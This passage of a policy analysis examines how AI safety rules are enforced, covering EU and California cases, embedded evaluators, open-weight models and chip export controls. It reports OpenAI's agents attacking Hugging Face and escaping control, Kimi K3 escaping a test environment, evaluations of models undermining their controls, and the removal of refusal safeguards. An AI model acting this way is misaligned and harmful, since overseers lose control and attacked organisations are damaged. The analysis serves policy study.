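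Mondaq separates the requests into two sets. The first, sent to developers including some of the most advanced, covered security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. Anyone can see that a public summary is missing, so these cases are little evidence of whether the Commission could catch a developer that falsified a safety test.

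By 11 October the Commission was still reviewing replies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which adds that a request does not establish a breach. Models on the market before August 2025 also have a transitional period until August 2027. No fine under the Act's rules for general-purpose models had been made public by early December. The Commission had been able to impose one for only four months, and it does fine large technology companies when it completes a case. In July it fined Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act.

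SB 53 has led to an accusation against OpenAI but no publicly known penalty. In February, Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported a watchdog group's allegation that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group accused the company of breaking its own safety commitments, which SB 53 makes enforceable once a large developer publishes them in its framework. OpenAI disputed the claim, and there has been no ruling on it.

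California's largest case relies on older laws. It concerns the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. He sued on 16 November, alleging a public nuisance and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law. His office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

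These older laws offer stronger remedies than SB 53. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He also argues that the company's public promises about safety were deceptive. If a court agrees, voluntary commitments could have legal consequences. Companies might respond by keeping their promises or by making vaguer ones.

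The case also shows how much a regulator depends on the company for evidence. According to the complaint, as quoted by Johnson (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, OpenAI responded to the subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI replies that it has published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. That concern is reasonable because punishing only the developers who disclose incidents gives the others a reason to keep quiet. Penalising concealment more heavily than the incident itself would reduce that incentive.

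Developers can also challenge a rule in court. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that Elon Musk's xAI sought to block a California law on disclosing training data, arguing that it would destroy trade secrets. OpenAI has moved towards regulation since the attack. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

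California also has a financial reason for caution. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. This money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, but a company could reasonably expect a state in this position to hesitate before seeking an order to shut down the company's main product.

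### Money, expertise and legal power

The probability p depends heavily on whether a regulator can examine a model without relying on the developer's account. Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* puts the annual budget of the main US testing centre, the Commerce Department's CAISSI, at $15 million. The UK's AI Security Institute has nearly $90 million, although American developers released 59 notable models in the previous year and British developers released one. If CAISSI had spent its whole budget testing those 59 models, it would have had about $250,000 for each.

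The American centre also has little law behind it. Lee and Hedlin point out that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous abilities to the government. The June order's testing scheme is voluntary, but Mowshowitz, in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, thinks developers will in practice have to take part. He cites Jessica Tillipman's point that a company will need to participate if it wants federal business. Lost government contracts are part of L in the deterrence condition. The threat of losing them can work quickly, but it depends on what the administration wants at the time, and it gives the government no leverage over a company that does not sell to it.

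Britain has more testing capacity but no licensing law for frontier models, so its institute relies on developers for access, which its expertise has helped it to get. In May 2026, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that the British institute had tested Anthropic's Mythos directly, while the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without obtaining access. The Commission could not yet enforce its rules then, but since August it has been able to demand access. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser, is building its own secure test environments and draws on a scientific panel of 60 experts.

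Lee and Hedlin find that the Chinese government has broad authority over technology companies, but some of its agencies have too little technical capacity. Many of the best-qualified people work at private research institutes, which cannot compel a company to hand over a model or its internal records. China also has no specialised central body equivalent to the American centre.

A larger budget would do little to help the American centre deal with an unwilling developer until the centre had a legal right to examine models. The Commission has that right but needs money to hire enough skilled staff to use it. Cerqueira Da Costa argued in April that European regulators had no tools for independent verification and would collect self-assessments that nobody checked. The planned test environments address part of this criticism, but they will not show the Commission what a company does with a model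 before putting it on the market.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September, Anthropic pledged to give outside evaluators employee-like access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly matched the pledge. The idea responds to a weakness of tests before release, in which an evaluator typically gives a finished model a set of tasks and studies its responses. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is difficult to make such results informative beyond the settings tested.

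Evaluators inside the company could compare versions of the model from different stages of training, read records from the company's monitoring systems and see how staff use the model before release. They could also ask why the company abandoned a test or overruled a warning. Evaluators who had seen unfavourable results would be more likely to notice if the company left them out of its public report.

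The investigation of the Hugging Face attack suggests how continued access helps evaluators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data, and OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. An evaluator who received one package of files and left could have missed the gaps or been unable to fill them.

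OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the controls placed on them. They will look at training, evaluations, internal use, and whether monitors could detect the relevant reasoning. Conventional pre-release tests largely cannot cover the last two. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter project, with six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment evaluations.

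ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model from during its training, depending on what each evaluation needs. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will also publish findings.

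This is much less than an employee can see. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with a member of staff who contacts them and is not on an approved list. OpenAI answers that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks the pilot may satisfy the White House accord, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's September pledge.

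Whether staff feel free to talk may matter as much as the formal terms. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying that they had violated its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that one wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account. Outsiders cannot easily judge who is right, but employees will tell evaluators less if they believe their former colleagues' account.

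Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic will pay Faculty directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory they assess. Faculty may still do honest work, but a critical report could put more than one contract at risk. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would bring their own funding.

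The companies also have some control over publication. Reuters reports that on 5 October both were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic's position appeared to have softened by 8 October. Anthropic says it lets evaluators it has previously worked with decide what to publish, but reserves the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI says it redacts confidential information but lets evaluators disclose whether the redactions were major. Apollo's agreement lets it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can learn what it was unable to check.

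METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack and praised the access they eventually received. They also said that fear of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had affected what they wrote and redacted. Unlike a tax inspector, an evaluator who needs another invitation has a reason to be tactful.

Embedded evaluators could increase the chance of detecting a breach, but under these voluntary arrangements they cannot penalise a developer, which can decline to renew their access. Representative Trahan has proposed that the federal government accredit private organisations to work inside the laboratories and call in federal or state enforcers when a company does not comply. Evaluators would then have a legal duty and someone to report to. Lee and Hedlin add that an industry body or government agency should select and pay the auditors, so that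 a developer could not replace one whose findings it disliked.

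## Open-weight models released from another country

A government may be unable to collect fines from a foreign developer that publishes its weights, and an order like the one that took Anthropic's newest models offline in June 2026 would achieve little. At most, it could lead Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, to switch off its own service, but everyone who had downloaded Kimi would still have it.

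### What publication takes away

The UK's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer cannot monitor or ban the people who run its published weights. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, remains in place when the weights are published. But anyone who has the weights can often undo it with a little further training, or with abliteration, a technique that finds and removes the internal pattern behind the refusals.

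Some open-weight models refuse little in the first place. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally declined one of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got round this by asking again. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, examined a model from another Beijing company in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a software flaw.

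In the Tech Policy Press article *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) replies that closed models can also lose their safeguards, through fine-tuning or distillation (training another model on their outputs). He concludes that the risk of losing safeguards is no reason to leave open models untested. The conclusion is sound, but a company fine-tunes a closed model on the developer's servers, where the developer can notice the safeguards being removed and close the account, whereas nobody supervises fine-tuning on a private machine. A useful test of an open-weight model would therefore measure what it can do after someone has removed its refusals.

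Testing a model achieves little if the testers have no power to act on the result, as the case of Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows. The company launched K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. The British and American centres tested it in the interval and published the results on 23 July (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, on a simulated corporate network. The network had no active defenders, so the result applies to small and weakly protected systems. Neither centre had the power to delay the release of the weights, and by mid-August MacCarthy was describing K3 as an open-weight model.

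### Where a state can still intervene

A state that cannot reach the developer may still be able to reach the companies that distribute the model, starting with hosting platforms. Most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face, an American company, and CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 there. A ban on hosting the model would stop casual downloads and break software that fetches it automatically. It would not affect copies that people already hold, file-sharing networks or platforms in other countries, such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

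A ban is also hard to enforce against modified copies. A platform can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, but changing a single weight changes the hash. National Law Review reports that Alibaba's Qwen family has passed one billion downloads and forms the base of roughly 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face. A ban on one Qwen model would have to cover the models derived from it, and the platform would depend on uploaders to say honestly which model they had modified.

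An order to a platform works best before the weights appear, and developers often give notice. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reported that Moonshot announced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 24 October and planned to publish the weights by 4 November, 11 days later. The interval for K3 was the same. A government with the legal power to act could use that time to test the hosted version and tell platforms in its jurisdiction not to carry the files. But a developer that expected this could publish without warning.

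Cloud providers matter because the largest open models need a lot of hardware. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is in the 3-trillion-parameter class. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 3 terabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so just loading the model takes at least 38 chips, or 19 if the weights are compressed to half a byte each. Few individuals own that many, so most would have to rent them or pay a company that already runs the model.

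A ban could easily stop Amazon, Google or Microsoft from offering a named model as a service. Stopping a customer who rents servers and loads the weights privately would be much harder, because the provider can see that a server is busy but not which model it is running. The ban would also miss foreign clouds, organisations with their own data centres, and anyone content with a smaller model.

App stores control a narrower channel. Removing a developer's app cuts off people who use the model on their phones, most of whom have no interest in downloading its weights. The developer's website may stay open, and the removal doesn't affect the weights.

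Business users respond to legal risk even without a ban. *Unlocking the Weights*, advice to companies from the law firm Cooley, recommends checking who made a model, where the developer trained it and whether trade restrictions apply, and planning for loss of access. A ban with penalties would therefore quickly remove a model from most large companies, but it would miss firms that do not know which model they are using. For example, Singapore's national language model moved to a Qwen base, and a customer who buys software built on such a model may never see the name Qwen.

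Public procurement is the simplest of these measures, since a government can decide what its own staff use and write the same condition into contracts. Even so, a ban can be challenged in court. In February 2026 the US president directed agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and a judge blocked parts of the action within a month, according to National Law Review. A procurement ban also applies only to government staff and suppliers, which excludes nearly all attackers.

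### The restrictions on DeepSeek

Governments tried several of these measures on DeepSeek in early 2025, after its chatbot became popular worldwide. On 30 January, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek had told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores.

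DeepSeek cooperated more with South Korea. In February it suspended new downloads of its app there while the privacy regulator examined how it handled personal data. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open. Downloads resumed in late April, after the company revised its privacy terms. Australia told government bodies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and devices, but private citizens could still use them.

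These measures mainly addressed data flowing to a Chinese company, and none prohibited the weights. Microsoft and Amazon added DeepSeek's R1 model to their cloud services in the same weeks. A business worried about sending data to China could therefore keep using the model by running it somewhere else. This addressed the privacy concern but would not have addressed a concern about what the model could do.

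Use of DeepSeek's models grew strongly afterwards. National Law Review cites a US government evaluation that found downloads up nearly 1,000 per cent since January 2025. It also puts Chinese models at roughly 61 per cent of the text processed in mid-2026 on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models. The restrictions that a few countries placed on the app therefore did not stop the model from spreading, although use may have fallen in Italy, South Korea or Australian ministries, which these worldwide figures do not measure separately.

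Some of the later users were criminals. In October 2026 researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries, according to the Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson. A ban on the app would not have affected anyone running the model from its weights.

### Whom a ban would deter

MacCarthy wants the US government to test open-weight models and ban those that fail. He accepts that copies would survive, but expects a ban covering Hugging Face and the large cloud providers to drive them underground, where ordinary companies would not want them. He argues that governments outlaw guns and child sexual abuse images even though some people still obtain both.

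He quotes the reply from AI reporter Tony Peng, who says weights spread worldwide within minutes. Peng argues that a US ban would stop legitimate American companies and researchers from using the weights, "while bad actors abroad would simply download them."

MacCarthy and Peng disagree partly because they are considering different harms. MacCarthy is concerned with ordinary use as well as deliberate misuse, and he points out that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment without anyone intending an attack. If a thousand companies each run a small risk of such an accident, a ban that persuades 900 of them to use another model removes about 90 per cent of the risk. Peng's objection has little force here, because the ban is meant to prevent accidents at the companies that obey it.

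If most of the danger comes from a few skilled groups, a ban that stops 90 per cent of users but none of those groups would barely reduce the danger. The ban could even increase it, because defenders would lose the model while attackers kept it. Moonshot argues that open weights help more organisations inspect and repair their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

Between these groups are people with harmful intentions but little skill or patience, such as a small-time fraudster who would use a convenient website but not assemble a server. A ban could stop many of them. It would have less effect on a criminal group that already rents machines under false names, and none on a foreign intelligence service.

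MacCarthy's second argument, which does not depend on erasing copies, is that the United States could gain leverage by making safety testing a condition of access to its market for every model, open or closed. Chinese developers would then have a commercial reason to submit to tests, and Beijing would have a reason to negotiate. In his view, the voluntary US review of August 2026 gave up this leverage by leaving out open-weight models. The leverage would be greatest over a company such as Alibaba, which sells cloud services abroad.

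### How long before an open model catches up

The best open models trail the leading closed ones, so a rule that covers only those closed models still gives defenders time to find and fix weaknesses before an equivalent model is available without safeguards. Estimates of this lag range from two months to more than seven, mostly because testers measured it differently.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the leading models between January and late May 2026. Epoch combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This standard is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of simulated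 re-runs of the data, so it may well still be behind. When Epoch required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier in its evaluation of May 2026. It used a method from school examinations that estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that the model solves the task is then

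p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>),

so a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. On this scale V4 Pro was closest to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks put the model only about two months behind.

The choice of tests explains much of this gap. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, V4 Pro scored 74 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 79. On PortBench, which CAISI built and kept private, they scored 44 and 60. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, and the test problems can leak into the training data. Epoch acknowledges that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and that its own figure may be too low for this reason.

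A regulator concerned with hacking needs to know how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking specifically. AISI tested models on 70 short cyber tasks and on simulated networks, where an attack takes many steps. GLM-5.2 compared better with closed models on the short tasks than on the long attacks. AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and because either poor planning or a lack of hacking skill may cause a model to stall. In CAISI's separate cyber tests, GLM-5.2 matched the same closed model as it had on AISI's short tasks.

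| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | Best available each day | Latest leader not significantly better | 4 on average, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI, general ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5 | About 8 |
| CAISI, general ability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 |
| CAISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | About 4 |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
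| AISI, short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
| AISI, simulated networks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 |

Four to eight months is a reasonable range for planning, and the lower end is more relevant to hacking. The interval may be shrinking, since AISI earlier measured six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Epoch's average, however, rose from three months in its earlier study to four.

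All these figures measure how long open developers took to match closed models that they have already matched, and the next advance may take longer to copy. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded. Three months later Kimi K3 was still well short of the leaders. According to UK AISI / CAISI, the strongest closed models achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome on an exploit test, in 20 of 41 cases on average, while K3 achieved it in none.

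A release rule can also change the interval it depends on, which is the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open model that matches it. Suppose a closed model would come out in January and an open model would match it in May. A 30-day review moves the closed release to February. If the open developer works independently, its model still arrives in May, so the capability is publicly available only behind safeguards for three months instead of four. If the open developer distils the closed model, its release probably slips too, and the interval stays at about four months. In either case, defenders gain from the review only if they have access to the closed model during the review.

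### Restraint by Chinese developers

In November 2026 Ding and Anderson reported that several leading Chinese companies were taking precautions when releasing models. Moonshot and Tencent had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of new models, and Alibaba had launched its latest flagship Qwen without publishing the weights. Z.ai had reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about vulnerabilities before releasing the weights in August. These examples count against an assumption often made in arguments for a ban, that foreign developers will publish whatever they can build.

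Moonshot gave the most detail. It removed cyber-related material from K3.1 Pro's training data and reinforcement learning exercises, while keeping general coding skills. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, the model scored 81.0 per cent on the company's own cyber benchmark, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these measures. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. That could matter a great deal if the extra failures are on the most dangerous tasks, but it would matter very little if an attacker can succeed by trying again. K3.1 Pro still outperformed its predecessor, so the filtering slowed the growth in hacking ability without reversing it.

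Moonshot also said it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That aim would still let it publish a model that equalled the best closed models, even though those run behind safeguards that an open model lacks.

Tencent excluded material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems when training its Hy4 model, according to a Reuters report relayed by Internetua. Its own security staff found no sign that the model increased the risk of hacking or made harmful biological experiments significantly easier. Tencent promised to publish the weights later, with a report on the tests.

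Outsiders can confirm only part of this. They can see that Alibaba has not published the weights of its new flagship. The evidence for the reductions at Moonshot and Tencent comes from the companies' own tests, and nobody had independently verified Moonshot's scores when it announced them. The joint British and American assessment covered the earlier K3, so it provides a baseline but no evidence that the new filtering works.

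Beijing's influence is plausible but does not explain everything. Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026) dates Beijing's proposed export controls to 16 October. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro eight days later, which is very little time to filter the data, train a model of that size and compare it with an unfiltered version, so it had probably begun before the proposal appeared. Z.ai's review in August also preceded the proposal. Officials may have told the companies privately what they wanted before October, but the companies had other reasons to act, including the summer's incidents at American laboratories and the published findings on K3.

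Alibaba's decision may have had little to do with safety. Ding and Anderson report no explanation from the company, and Epoch's data list earlier Qwen models, including Qwen3-Max in September 2025, as available only through Alibaba's own service. Keeping the weights private lets a company charge for access. A company that withholds weights for this reason still keeps a dangerous model under its control, but it could lose that reason if a rival began to win customers by giving its weights away.

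If the draft becomes law, it may restrain Chinese developers more than any foreign ban, because the Chinese government has power over their offices, staff and revenue. But its purpose would differ from that of a safety rule. Charles Li, an analyst at the security research group TeamT5, told Bloomberg that the government increasingly sees these abilities as strategic assets. An export control would let a company remove hacking ability from the model it publishes and supply the full version to customers at home, including the state. There is no evidence that Moonshot has done this, but its own comparison shows that it has had both versions.

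Foreign governments can check part of the claim once the weights are public. A testing centre could download K3.1 Pro, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, and measure its abilities without Moonshot's permission, but it would need the company's help to repeat the comparison with the unfiltered version. The centre could also train the published model further on hacking material and record how quickly the missing ability returned. If that took a few days on rented chips, the filtering would hinder careless users but not a capable attacker.

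## Export controls on chips and models as a precedent

Governments already use export controls to try to keep AI chips, and occasionally AI models, away from particular buyers. The controls cover foreign companies that never agreed to them, and those on chips take effect before anyone has trained a model. The record of these controls is therefore useful evidence of how well a state can enforce its rules against people who want to evade them.

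### How an export control works

An export control starts with a list of items. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists advanced chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

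The exporter then has to check the destination, the buyer and the use, because any of these can make a licence necessary. In many cases, moving a chip out of Germany needs no American licence, but selling one to a Chinese company's German subsidiary does. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that the requirement applies to any company whose ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company itself is.

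The duties continue after the first sale. Sending the chips on from Malaysia to China is a re-export and needs its own licence. A data centre that already owns chips may also need permission before it starts using them for a restricted purpose, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

A person who wilfully breaks these rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine per violation. Civil penalties can reach twice the value of the transaction, so they grow with the size of the deal, unlike California's fixed maximum for AI developers. If a smuggler makes a 20 per cent profit on a shipment worth V, the maximum penalty deters when the chance of paying it is at least 0.2V / 2V = 0.1. BIS can also cut an offender off from American exports, which hurts a foreign company even if no American court can seize its money.

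An export control depends mainly on who receives an item and why, whereas a release rule depends on whether a model is safe enough to make available at all. Models are also harder to track than advanced chips, which are made by a few firms and can each be in only one place at a time. A model can be copied without removing the original, and people on another continent can use it without moving it.

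| | Chip | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the recipient gets | A physical object | Answers, while the weights stay with the developer | A file to copy and run |
| Who can refuse | Chipmaker, server maker, customs office | The developer, at every request | The developer, until publication |
| What an authority can count | Chips made, sold and installed | Accounts and requests | Downloads from cooperating platforms |
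| Main ways round a control | Smuggling, front companies, renting abroad | False accounts, subsidiaries, distillation | None needed after publication |

### Smuggled chips

AI chips can be counted, but smugglers still move them in large numbers. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, used a probabilistic model to extrapolate from known cases. It estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would have supplied about 10 per cent of the training capacity that China acquired that year, but the estimates ranged from 1 to 40 per cent.

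Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a later, higher estimate that covers a longer period. It puts the total smuggled through 2025 at a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of that many H100 chips), with a 90 per cent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so the lower end is right only if almost no smuggling went undiscovered. Epoch says this documented amount equals about a quarter of the compute that China bought legally or made itself, which implies about 1.2 million from those sources. If the median is right, smuggling supplied roughly a third of the combined total of about 1.9 million.

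Customs records provide a separate way to check for smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Customs offices can classify the same goods differently, so the gap does not prove smuggling. If each chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, the $3.2 billion gap would equal 80,000 chips.

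Prosecutions show how the smuggling works. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips using false shipping papers. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. They alleged that this company bought about $2.5 billion of servers and that the group set out dummy machines to satisfy inspectors. They did not charge Super Micro.

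Even larger sales are under scrutiny. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed, some of whose chips may have gone to China, though nobody has proved this. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* identifies 11 smuggling tactics, from the initial purchase to shipment through third countries, and concludes that evasion is probably more common than people suspect.

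BIS has few people to look for chip smuggling. In 2025 a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australasia, the region through which much of the suspected smuggling passes. The bureau's budget that year was about $191 million, not much more than the value of the chips in the Houston case, and it had to cover every other kind of controlled export too.

### Checking where a chip is

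A chip that could prove its location would reduce the need for visits. The Chip Security Act, a bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require a location check on advanced chips sold abroad and require exporters to tell BIS if they learned that chips had been diverted.

The usual proposal relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. A signal covers at most 300 kilometres per millisecond, and it has to go both ways, so a reply that takes t milliseconds proves that the chip is within

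d = 300t / 2 = 150t kilometres.

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it must be less than 600 kilometres away. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there takes at least 25 milliseconds, and a smuggler can only add to that delay.

The method fails if someone extracts the key and puts it in another device in Singapore. It also cannot distinguish a smuggled chip that stays offline from one stored in a warehouse, so the rule would need a procedure for chips that do not respond. For example, BIS might send an inspector or refuse the buyer further shipments. Inspectors would still have far fewer places to visit than they do now.

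Nvidia has publicly opposed building backdoors or remote off switches into its chips, and in July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned the company over alleged security risks of this kind. A location check does not need an off switch, and by December 2025 Nvidia had developed optional software that could help customers locate their chips. But a location check alone would not prevent a customer in Shanghai from having a model trained on a chip in Singapore.

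### Renting chips abroad

For several years Chinese companies could rent chips that American export controls barred them from buying. The controls of October 2023 covered chips "for an entity" with its headquarters in China but did not expressly mention renting out the chips' computing power, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, and data centres there sold computing to Chinese customers. The controls displaced the work to other countries without stopping it.

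BIS restricted the practice with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from China, Macau or another embargoed country. That is the capacity of about 758 H100s (12,000,000 / 15,832). Linked data centres count together towards the threshold. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

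The limit would prevent the largest training runs but not smaller ones. At 40 per cent of peak performance, 757 H100s would take just over a year to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the European threshold for systemic risk, and more than ten years to reach 10<sup>26</sup>. A company could rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected operators. It would struggle to combine the chips in one training run without linking the data centres, but it could easily divide research experiments among them.

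The rule also makes it hard for exporters to plead ignorance. "Knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, and exporters must collect the data centre's own checks on its customers' identity and ownership. If the data centre will not answer, the law presumes that the exporter knows of the forbidden use unless the exporter can resolve the doubt. A release rule could copy this by treating a developer's refusal to provide test records as evidence of a breach, which would leave the regulator with less to prove.

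The rule has gaps. It does not cover Chinese companies that rent chips in American data centres, because those chips have not been exported. It requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American-owned recipients if the exporter files monthly reports. Governments that tolerate evasion may themselves face penalties, including import restrictions, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

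BIS also maintains that renting to Chinese companies on this scale has been illegal since 2023. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. The House does not seem to have read the law as BIS does, since it voted 369 to 22 for a bill to cover remote access (Introl, *BIS Export Policy Shift*). A data centre operator could reasonably have believed that its business was lawful, and punishing it now would discourage others from disclosing similar contracts.

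### Licensed sales of the H200

An export control also depends on the government's willingness to keep refusing licences. In late 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers. The H200 belongs to the older Hopper generation, but the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still mainly used Hopper chips in December 2025.

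A January 2026 rule replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for exports of advanced AI chips to China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists conditions including independent testing in the United States and a cap on sales to China at half the quantity sold to American customers. Buyers also had to prevent barred organisations from using the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

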